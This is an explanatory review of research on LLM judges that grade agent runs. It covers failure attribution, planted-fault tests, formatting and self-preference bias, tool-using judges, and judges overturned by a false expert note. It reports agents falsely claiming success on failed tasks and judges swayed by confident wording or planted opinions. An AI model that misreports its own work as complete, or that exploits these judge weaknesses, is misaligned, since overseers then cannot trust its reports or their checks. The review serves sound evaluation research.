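A developer who already knows that a run failed may just want a judge to find the cause. Researchers call this failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail. In systems with several agents, a judge can also get credit for naming the right agent, which is easier than finding the step because one agent may take many steps.

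The best-known test is Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs by teams of agents. The first published methods identified the exact step that caused the failure in 25.5% of runs in one part of the collection and 8.8% in the other. Newer models have not solved the problem with simple prompting. In *DeFA*'s 2026 comparison, judges that went through the run step by step found the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs. They came within three steps of it in about 60%, which is close enough to show an engineer roughly where to look.

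*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that switching to GPT-5.1 did not consistently improve results. Some runs had several plausible failure points. In many of its "wrong" answers, GPT-5.1 picked a later step in the same chain of errors, such as the one where the agent submitted the bad answer. A strict score counts these as complete misses.

TRAIL, a collection of 148 runs with 841 labelled errors, sets a broader task, in which the judge must list every error with its location and type. Its main score, joint accuracy, requires both location and type to be right, but papers describe it differently. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the share of the judge's reported errors that match a labelled one. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which used TRAIL's official scoring program, defines it as the share of labelled errors that the judge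 found. A judge that reported an error at every step could do well on the second definition and badly on the first, so TRAIL scores from different papers may not be comparable.

A more basic problem is that always naming the last step, without reading anything, is right 67% to 96% of the time on the failed τ-bench runs collected in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). This works because most of these failures are omissions, where the agent gives up or hands the customer to a human with the task unfinished. No particular step made success impossible, so by convention the label goes on the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end.

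To find failures with a real turning point, they replayed the runs. They carried out the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database to get the target state, then looked for the agent's earliest change to the database after which those actions could no longer reach that state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step. On those, always naming the last step was barely better than chance.

One proposed measure subtracts the score of the best position-only rule from a judge's score. If a judge is right 80% of the time on runs where the last-step rule is right 75% of the time, it scores 5 percentage points. By this measure, none of the methods tested in the same study beat the position-only rule on omissions, although several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

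### Flagging a fault without detecting it

The same kind of correction applies to judges that only have to say whether a run is faulty. In the refund study, Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs by changing one thing in a correct run, such as removing the eligibility check. Each faulty run therefore has a clean original that is otherwise the same, and a judge that has really detected the fault should flag the faulty run and pass the original. Paired discrimination measures this:

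paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

Suppose a judge flags 60 of 100 faulty runs and 55 of the clean originals. Its recall is 60%, but its paired discrimination is only 0.05, and most of its flags on the faulty runs had nothing to do with the faults.

Mohammadi ran the reply-only judge and the step judge on the same 14-billion-parameter model and instructed the step judge to check each step. The table shows their paired discrimination on the six kinds of fault.

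| Planted fault | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0 | 1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stops before acting | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The first four faults don't change the reply, so the reply-only judge could not detect them. Yet its recall on these faults was between 34% and 76%, depending on the kind, because it flagged some correct replies whether or not a fault had been planted. For example, it flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full-price refund, so it also flagged most of the runs of that type with planted faults. When Mohammadi repeated the test two months later with the same model and a newer version of the software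 that runs it, recall on these faults fell to between 20% and 26%. Discrimination was zero in both tests.

The step judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, the true wrong-fail rate could be as high as 3.6%, but this is the best result for a model judge in any of the studies here.

The step judge was poor at checking the reply, even though its input included the reply. In one run the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, which appeared in none of the tool results. The judge found no fault in any of the six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. The test included four invented promises. The judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A majority vote over three attempts did not help, because when the judge missed a promise,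 all three attempts usually missed it.

### What the good results depended on

A judge needs access to the evidence that determines whether a run succeeded. In Naagarajan and Streif's τ-bench runs, success depends on the final state of the database, and a failed run can end with the same polite handover as a successful one. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that read the conversations labelled 99% of the runs as failures. Its stated probabilities did not rank failed runs above successful ones, and counting the steps separated the two groups better.

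A judge needs the decisive evidence to be present and easy to find, so more material does not always help. Wan and colleagues gave a judge the one screenshot that settled the question, then added others from the same run. Its verdicts got worse as they added more, but meaningless images of the same size did no harm. In Lù and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini found 46% of loops when given the text of the final page, but only 17% when also given a screenshot.

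Explicit instructions also matter. Mohammadi showed the 14-billion-parameter judge every step but asked only whether the reply was sound. On the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, the judge's paired discrimination fell from 1.00 to 0.69. It still caught every refund made without the check or for the wrong amount, but it flagged only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy.

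*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) makes the checks even more explicit. The system first writes down constraints that the run should satisfy, then tests them at each step and records the evidence for every violation. A model judge then reads this log and names the critical step. The researchers report that, on 170 failed runs they had labelled by hand, the system improved accuracy in locating that step by 75% on average over earlier methods. If this gain is relative, it would raise an accuracy of 25% to about 44%.

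The refund procedure is also unusually easy to check. The eight-rule checker caught every instance of four of the six kinds of fault, with no false alarms on clean runs. Mohammadi later added a rule that required the agent to call the tools in the right order, and it caught all 50 runs in which the agent had skipped the policy. But the same rule flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other eight rules had passed, because real agents do not always follow the exact sequence.

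Finally, planted faults are simpler than natural ones. Each of Mohammadi's faulty runs has exactly one fault at a known step. Who&When Pro, a newer and much larger collection, uses a similar method. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures. This method produces reliable labels, but it also guarantees that every failure has a decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif could confirm a decisive step in only 11% of the failures they replayed.

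Mohammadi ran a small test of how well the results carry over to natural faults. The 14-billion-parameter model itself acted as the refund agent in 60 runs. In 13 of them the rule checker found a fault or the outcome was wrong, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step judge caught only six of these, whereas it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the October repeat of the main test. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a proper resolution. None of the planted faults had imitated this. The judge also flagged four of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, and all four contained a repeated call.

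The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the 47 others. Its two flag rates differed by 46 percentage points, compared with 38 for the step judge. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to show which judge is better, especially as the same model was both agent and judge and the checker can't detect two of the six kinds of fault. But the step judge no longer had the large advantage it had on planted faults, because the agent's own mistakes often showed in the reply.

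## What sways a judge besides correctness

A judge may pass a faulty run because it lacked evidence of the fault, or because it had the evidence but gave more weight to something else, such as the agent's confident tone. Experiments show both kinds of error. Access to files and databases helps a judge that lacks evidence, but not one that disregards what it finds.

### Failures that sound like successes

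A false success is a failed run in which the agent claims to have completed the task. For example, it may tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database holds no refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 τ²-Bench runs by eight models and found that 616 of the 1,730 failed runs were false successes. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

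To test whether judges notice false successes, Advani gave five models a sample of 295 runs, made up of false successes, real successes and failures the agent had admitted. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was. Advani converted these answers into a suspicion score, which is 0.1 when a judge is 90% confident that the task is complete and 0.9 when it is 90% confident that the task is incomplete.

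The results are given as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, this is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting half. Suppose two false successes score 0.8 and 0.4, and two real successes score 0.6 and 0.1. The false success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are.

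| Judge | Whole run | Closing message removed | Whole run plus full task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |

The other three prompts were a checklist, a turn-by-turn review and a version without any of the agent's own messages. All the judges did poorly, and none scored above 0.61 with any of these prompts. The comparison used about 200 runs, so chance alone could shift a value by 0.08, and most of the differences in the table mean little.

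Advani's explanation is that judges take a confident closing message as evidence of success. Three of the judges gave runs with such messages suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs in which the agent admitted failure. When Advani had admissions of failure rewritten as claims of success, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. The wording therefore matters, but it doesn't seem to be the main problem, because hiding the closing message raised AUROC by less than 0.08 at best. The judges must also have struggled to recognise failure from the tool calls and their results.

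The full task specification included the list of expected actions, which the agent never saw, so a judge could have compared what the agent did with what it should have done. Yet the specification helped two of the three judges only slightly and the third not at all, which suggests that they used their information badly. However, Advani describes shortening tool results to 300 characters when turning runs into text for a classifier, and if the judges read the same shortened text, they may have missed decisive details. Some of the "failures" may also be disputable, because Cao found ambiguous tasks in τ²-Bench. The judges are also older models, and developers have since released better ones.

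Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email, payments and music. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database instead of writing to a customer. The set contains 1,879 failed runs by four older models, and in 1,425 of them the agent recorded "success". Three judges read the lists of calls from 200 of the failed runs, half false successes and half admitted failures. The best AUROC was 0.54.

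This result is weak evidence that judges miss failures, because all 200 runs had failed. The AUROC here measures whether a judge was more confident that a run had failed when the agent misreported the failure than when the agent admitted it. The prompt asked only whether the agent had completed its task, so a judge that correctly answered "no" every time with the same confidence would score 0.5. The judges also had limited information, since they saw the calls but not what the calls returned, and one of the three prompts left out the task.

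Advani believes that the judges took the amount of activity as a sign of success, but does not measure this, and the run lengths do not clearly support it. False successes were shorter than admitted failures on the easiest tasks (23 calls against 37) but longer on the hardest (51 against 34).

### A word counter that beat the judges

Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and word pairs, and tested them on tasks left out of training. One reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-Bench, and one that counted call names instead of words reached 0.95 on AppWorld.

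The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled runs of the same kind, while the judges were given no examples. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, it scored only 0.67 to 0.70, not far above the best judge. Adding about 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain brought one version back to 0.83.

The τ²-Bench labels are a further problem because they came largely from text patterns. The benchmark's program determined which runs had failed, and those failures were labelled false successes if a search found a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been processed" in the last message. Real successes didn't need to contain such a phrase, so a classifier can use the wording to help distinguish the two groups without detecting any failure.

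To check for this, Advani trained a version without the last message. Its AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.934 for a version that read only the last message. But the check appears to have used a random split, with the same tasks in the training and test data, so the classifier may have learned which tasks agents tend to fail. The AppWorld labels do not have this problem because they come from a database field.

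One practical claim in the paper is unsound because it seems to compare results from different mixes of runs. Advani reports that if a team reviewed the 10% most suspicious runs, the classifier would catch 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. But the precision figures, 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, imply that about 7% of the classifier's runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. In the judge's mix, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could catch only a little over a fifth of the false successes.

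### Formatting, length and stated reasoning

Judges also respond to how an answer looks. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted answer minus the share in which it chose the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

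Length had a less consistent effect. When one answer was almost three times as long as the other but no better, Llama and the two Gemini models tended to prefer the longer one, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. All five usually recognised when the shorter answer was incomplete. These tests used older models and single answers, so they apply most directly to judges that grade an agent's final reply.

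A judge's verdict can also change when an agent's stated reasoning changes but its actions stay the same. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports this for agents that use websites.

### Letting the judge look for itself

An agentic judge can check an agent's account of what happened by opening the files or querying the database. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea and tested it on three coding systems, which worked on 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three experts debated until they agreed on whether each system had met each requirement. The researchers then added abilities to a judge one at a time and measured how often it matched the experts' verdicts on one of the systems, OpenHands.

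| What the judge could do | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about a requirement | 65.0% |
| … and see how the project's files relate | 76.0% |
| … and read the files | 82.2% |
| … and locate the files that matter for a requirement | 90.4% |
| … and extract passages from long texts, such as the record of the run | 90.2% |

Missing information clearly caused many of the errors here, but adding abilities to the judge did not always help. A memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because a mistake about one requirement carried over to later ones. The final judge took about two hours for the whole test, compared with 11 minutes for a judge without these abilities, although the two cost about the same.

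*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with and without tools more broadly, on 516 runs involving web research, files, databases and office documents. With tools, the F1 score for recognising successes rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that passed every run would score 62 to 67 on the five sets of file, database and office tasks, where nearly half the runs are successes. Without tools, GPT-5 mini scored below that baseline on four of the five sets. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, scored 75.1 overall, which is higher than GPT-5 mini with tools but lower than DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools.

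The gain came mostly from fewer wrong fails, as DeepSeek-V3.2's error rates show:

| Task set | Wrong passes, without tools | Wrong passes, with tools | Wrong fails, without tools | Wrong fails, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| Presentations | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Text documents | 39% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

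Even with access to the files, the judge passed about half of the faulty file runs. On one of the two sets of web research tasks, its wrong passes rose from 21% to 36% when it had tools. GPT-5 mini's results were more mixed. Its wrong passes on spreadsheets fell from 37% to 9%, for example, but its wrong fails on databases rose slightly.

Shi and colleagues also sorted the errors that DeepSeek-V3.2 still made when judging with tools. In its standard mode, it had failed to use a tool, or used the wrong one, in at most 22% of the errors on any task set. In the rest, it had misread what a tool returned or reasoned wrongly from correct evidence. In one case, an agent was told to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the contents of all the files, considered both a strict and a lenient reading of the instruction,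 and passed the run because it found the agent's reading defensible. The official test required every copy to be moved. More evidence would not have changed the judge's verdict, and the instruction may have been unclear.

More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium effort but 73.8 at high effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better with its reasoning mode on. In a smaller test with four other judges, tools helped in every case except Claude Sonnet 4.5 on file tasks, where its score fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

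### A false note from an expert

A judge's prompt often includes earlier opinions about the run, such as a reviewer's comment or the result of a cheaper first check. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such an opinion is wrong. Their four agentic judges graded runs from three parts of AJ-Bench, from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has command-line tasks, and from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real software faults. Programs supplied the correct verdicts. Each judge graded every run three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. Each judge then repeated the process with an added note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

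| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% |

These percentages pool all the runs. The paper's headline figure, that the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, matches Opus 4.7's average when each dataset counts equally. Results for individual judges on individual datasets ranged from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified to 77% (36 of 47 correct verdicts) for Qwen3-235B on database tasks. Sonnet 4.6 produced the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench runs itself, so a bias toward its own work may have made the note less likely to overturn its verdicts there.

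Because the note always contradicted the judge, it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. All four judges changed their verdicts more often in those cases, which shows that their own evidence still influenced them. But they started with about three correct verdicts for every wrong one, so the corrections offset the new errors only for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and lost the most accuracy with it, falling to 62% even with the corrections included.

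A judge can have strong evidence that a run succeeded and still fail it. In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge checked the records and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it made much the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it failed the run, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

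Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. A panel of three models compared the judges' work with and without the note and found over-trust in 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of the Opus judge's (the paper gives its version as both 4.6 and 4.7). Over-trust was less dominant in the two smaller judges. In other harmful reversals, the judge invented a reason to agree with the note or stopped investigating early. For example, an agent had analysed 12 made-up employee records instead of about 240,000 real salaries. The judge counted the real records and found the problem when it had no note, but never looked at them when the note said the work was complete.

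The panel was not very reliable, and one of its models matched human labels no better than chance. But human annotation supported the main finding. Three annotators independently classified 97 harmful reversals from all four judges, and their majority labels attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to a poorer investigation and 9% to invented evidence. So in most cases the judge had the right evidence and had drawn the right conclusion from it.

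Some of this deference may have been reasonable, since the judge was not told that the note was false and a real expert's confident verdict is good evidence. In a separate test on failed runs, Sonnet 4.6 sensibly gave the most weight to a claim from an expert, less to the same claim from an automated checker, and the least to one from another LLM judge. But some of the deference is hard to defend. A remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run still overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note. In the database example, the judge had already counted the records, so an unexplained opinion should not have outweighed the count.

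For the two Claude judges, reversals were somewhat more common in runs where they took more turns. Brown and colleagues may be right that telling such a judge to investigate more won't fix the problem, but this result doesn't establish it, because the judges chose how long to investigate and probably spent more turns on the difficult runs.

### Lenient by default, harsh on request

On four of the five datasets, the note more easily pushed judges into failing good work than into passing bad work:

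| Dataset | Correct passes turned into fails | Correct fails turned into passes |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

Judges are often lenient without any prompting. Fan and colleagues looked closely at two judges, and both marked too many steps correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed about half of the faulty file runs even with tools. A lenient judge can still be easier to talk out of a pass than out of a fail. It fails a run mainly when the fault is obvious, and an obvious fault is hard to argue away. Its passes may rest on less evidence, which would make them easier to overturn.

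A fail is also easier to justify than a pass, because a run fails if it misses a single requirement, so one debatable detail is enough. In one file-sorting task, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 21 files, then failed the run because some placements were "debatable". To pass a faulty run, a judge has to explain away a concrete fault. SWE-bench Verified may be the exception because its runs often contain tests that the agent passed, which make a false claim of failure less convincing and a false claim of success more convincing. Brown and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it.

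The same judge may pass too much when it works alone and fail too much when its prompt contains a reviewer's complaint, so a team can't correct for a judge's leniency once and assume the correction will hold.

### Reducing the effect of earlier opinions

The wording of a note makes a large difference. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a list of seven to nine kinds of error and asked which ones each failed run contained. When told in a note that the run contained all of them, the judge marked 65% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked. When asked in a note to verify them, it marked only 22%. Some of the added marks may have been right, since nobody had established which errors the runs contained, but asking a judge to check for errors is safer than asserting that they are present.

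They also tried four safeguards with Sonnet 4.6. The best was an added instruction that warned the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and told it to reach its own conclusion. This cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each requirement lowered the share of correct verdicts overturned only to 16%, as one would expect if the judge already has the evidence and disregards it.

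The instruction cut harmful reversals by about 70% and helpful ones by 60%, so in relative terms it removed more of the note's harm than of its benefit, although Brown and colleagues stress that the safeguards do the opposite. Most verdicts are also correct to begin with, so more of them are open to harmful reversals than to helpful ones. For a judge that is right 75% of the time, the reversal rates imply that a contradicting note would lower accuracy to 69% without the instruction and to about 74% with it. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other influences. A team could also have the judge record its verdict before it sees any earlier review, but the researchers did not test this.

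## Self-preference and preference for related models

Suppose a team compares two groups of refund agents, one running on developer A's models and the other on developer B's. A judge model from developer A scores the runs from 1 to 7, and A's agents average 5.8 while B's average 4.9. The judge may favour models from its own developer, but A's agents may also have done better work, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

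A judge shows self-preference if it scores its own model's work higher than equally good work by an unrelated model. Family preference is the same bias towards other models from the judge's developer or lineage. If a judge from developer A scores A's agents higher than other agents because their work is better, the judge is not biased. A lenient judge scores every agent's work too high. So if A's judge scores A's agents above the 4.8 they get from developer B's judge, A's judge may be more lenient with all agents.

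### Why a raw score gap proves nothing

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had models compare pairs of chat answers, one of them written by the judge itself. When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B judged each other's answers against their own, Qwen preferred its own in 52.3% of comparisons and Llama preferred Qwen's in 50.0%. The combined verdicts of three other models, which served as the reference, favored Qwen's answers in 54.5%. The difference between Qwen's and Llama's verdicts suggests that at least one of them favored its own answers, but compared with the reference, Qwen if anything underrated its own.

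Chen and colleagues therefore measure self-preference as the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the reference picks the judge's answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, the difference is −2.2 points. People agreed with the reference on 74 of 100 pairs, so it is imperfect too.

By this measure, small models looked far more biased than large ones. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters scored 41.7 points, while one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Some of this is probably due to poor judgement rather than favouritism. The smallest model compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, which were surely much better. If its own answers were better in 8% of comparisons, a judge that chose at random would still pick them 50% of the time, and would score 42 points for self-preference without favouring either model.

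Tasks with checkable answers help because the correct grade doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose a program has established which refund runs failed, and a judge passes 30% of the failed runs by models from its own family but only 20% of those by other models. All of these runs failed, so better results can't explain the difference. The difference could still arise without bias if the family's failures are harder to spot, for instance because its agents get everything right except the refund amount.

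Checkable tasks can also show that a judge's preference is deserved. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues cite Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues' *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which found on such tasks that some apparent self-preference reflected better answers.

### Separating bias from quality and leniency

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores as the measure of quality and fit an equation to the judges' scores. Leaving out an adjustment for the grading criterion, it is:

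judge's score = judge's usual level + slope × human score + own-model bonus + family bonus + error

The usual level measures the judge's leniency, and the slope measures how closely its scores follow the human scores. The own-model bonus applies only to the judge's own work, and the family bonus only to work by related models. In the paper's example, the usual level is zero, the slope is 0.8 and the own-model bonus is 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

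Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded one another's answers. Three people also scored each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1, but a difference of that size could decide a comparison between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

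The method depends on the human scores measuring quality accurately. If they are noisy, the fitted slope is too shallow, and some of the real quality of a strong model's answers is counted as own-model bonus. That would produce much the same pattern as the one observed, with a bonus for two of the strongest models and a penalty for a weak one. The raters' chance-corrected agreement was low, averaging 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Two results count against this explanation. The bonuses remained when scores from an unrelated family of judges replaced the human ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured older, weaker Claude models.

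A team without human scores can compare two judges instead. The table completes the invented example from the start of this section:

| | A's agents | B's agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from A | 5.8 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Judge from B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A's judge scores A's agents 1.0 points higher than B's judge does, but scores B's agents only 0.4 points higher, so the gap between the judges is 0.6 points larger for A's agents. That 0.6 would stay the same if A's judge became half a point more generous to everyone, because both gaps would grow equally. It would also stay the same if A's agents did better work and both judges raised their scores by the same amount.

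But the calculation can't show which judge is biased. A's judge may overrate A's agents, or B's judge may underrate them or overrate B's. The judges may also value different things, such as speed and thoroughness, that their related agents happen to be good at. The method also works only if both judges spread their scores equally widely. If B's judge squeezes its scores into a third of the range, a gap of 0.9 becomes 0.3, which produces the same 0.6 difference even if neither judge favours its related agents.

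### Where the preference might come from

One proposed explanation for self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. The best-known early evidence, summarised in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found in 2024 that models could identify their own text. The better a model was at this, the more strongly it preferred that text. This is a correlation, so recognition may not be the cause.

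Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the text is more familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can measure how predictable a judge finds a text. In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges gave tokens in answers from their own family a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for answers from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. They warn that this does not show that familiarity causes the preference, because something else, including real quality, could make an answer both more predictable and more highly rated.

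Chen and colleagues came closer to an experiment by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. With one style, the self-preference of the Llama 3.1 8B base model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This fits the familiarity explanation, but the rewriting may also have narrowed the difference in quality between the answers, which would lower the score of any judge that partly guesses.

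A judge can also favour a related model because both make the same mistakes, even if it does not recognise the model's text or find it more familiar. If both misread a refund policy as allowing returns after 60 days, one will mark the other's wrongful refund as correct. Hiding the agent's name or rewriting its messages would not help. Awuni and colleagues cite evidence from Goel and colleagues (2025) that judges favour models that behave similarly to them. Models from different developers can behave alike, so choosing a judge from another developer may not remove this bias.

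### Evidence from agent runs

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested the effect using τ²-Bench customer-service runs. They ran 14 models from six developers, most at two randomness settings, which gave 25 agents and about 3,700 conversations. Two Claude and two GPT judges read the full records, including tool calls, and scored the service from 1 to 7. The benchmark's outcome check provided a separate success rate for each agent.

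The judge Claude Opus 4.8 scored agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the difference was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, the corresponding figure was 0.67 points. Bodhwani and colleagues interpret this as self-preference and call the measure scale-invariant, but it corrects only for a constant difference between judges' scores. On retail tasks, Sonnet 4.5's scores spanned 4.56 points and GPT-5.4's spanned 3.56. Since Claude agents received scores about 1.3 points higher than the others on average, the wider range alone could account for roughly 0.3 of the 0.67 points.

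The rankings also raise doubts about which judge was biased. The two Claude Opus 4.6 agents came first and second by success rate, but Opus 4.8 ranked them fourth and sixth, and GPT-5.5 ranked them ninth and eighth. Both judges gave the top three places to GPT agents. Opus 4.8 ranked five of the six Claude agents lower than their success rates would, and GPT-5.5 ranked all six lower than Opus 4.8 did. Some of the 0.75 points may therefore come from GPT-5.5 underrating Claude agents. But the scores also covered quality of service, so a ranking that differs from the order by success rate is not necessarily wrong.

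Whatever its source, the effect changed the overall ranking little. The rankings by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All four judges' rankings also correlated with the ranking by success rate, at 0.84 to 0.94. The wide range of success rates, from 28% to 87%, made such high correlations easier to reach. Among the 11 best agents, the correlations were only 0.25 to 0.51, which chance could explain. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, Opus 4.8 preferred the less successful one in 31% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 39%. Some of these apparent errors must come from uncertainty in the benchmark, since the strong agents' success rates each had a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

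A bias of 0.75 points matters more if a team sets a fixed pass mark. With a mark of 5, the bias would make an agent whose work deserves 4.5 pass, even if the ranking stayed the same. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend setting the mark with a judge from another model family.

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had seven models handle simulated customer complaints and four models grade the completed conversations. To remove differences in leniency and range, they expressed each judge's scores in standard deviations from that judge's average. They then subtracted from each result the other three judges' average standardised score for the same conversation.

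| Judge | Extra credit for its own model (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 0.09 |

Each judge gave its largest bonus to its own model, and none of the four bonuses is likely to be due to chance. This is good evidence of self-preference on whole conversations, but not of family preference. The GPT-5 judge gave GPT-4o no clear bonus and scored GPT-4o mini lower than the other judges did. The DeepSeek judge also gave another developer's model, GPT-5, a bonus of 0.13, almost as large as the one it gave itself. The practical effect was again small, and all four judges ranked GPT-5 first and DeepSeek second.

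In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judge whether models replied acceptably to prompts involving risks to children. When they adjusted for each judge's strictness and each model's overall record, the odds of a judge calling a reply unacceptable were about 30% lower if the judge's own model had written it. A reply with a 30% chance of rejection by an unrelated judge would then have about a 23% chance of rejection by its own model. A simpler comparison of each model's failure rate under the different judges showed no strong sign of self-preference. Opus 4.6 has 70% of the weight in the benchmark's combined verdict, but it still had relatively few failures when the researchers removed its votes.

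### Judges from other families and mixed panels

A team can avoid some of this bias by choosing a judge unrelated to the agents, or by combining judges from several families. Awuni and colleagues studied mixed panels using four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 chat prompts, with each pair presented in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge graded its own answers, so any favouritism was towards related models.

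The study found that a common way of calculating family preference gives misleading results, as the results for two of the families show. Support here means the share of comparisons won. When reversing the order of the two options changed the winner, each option got half a win.

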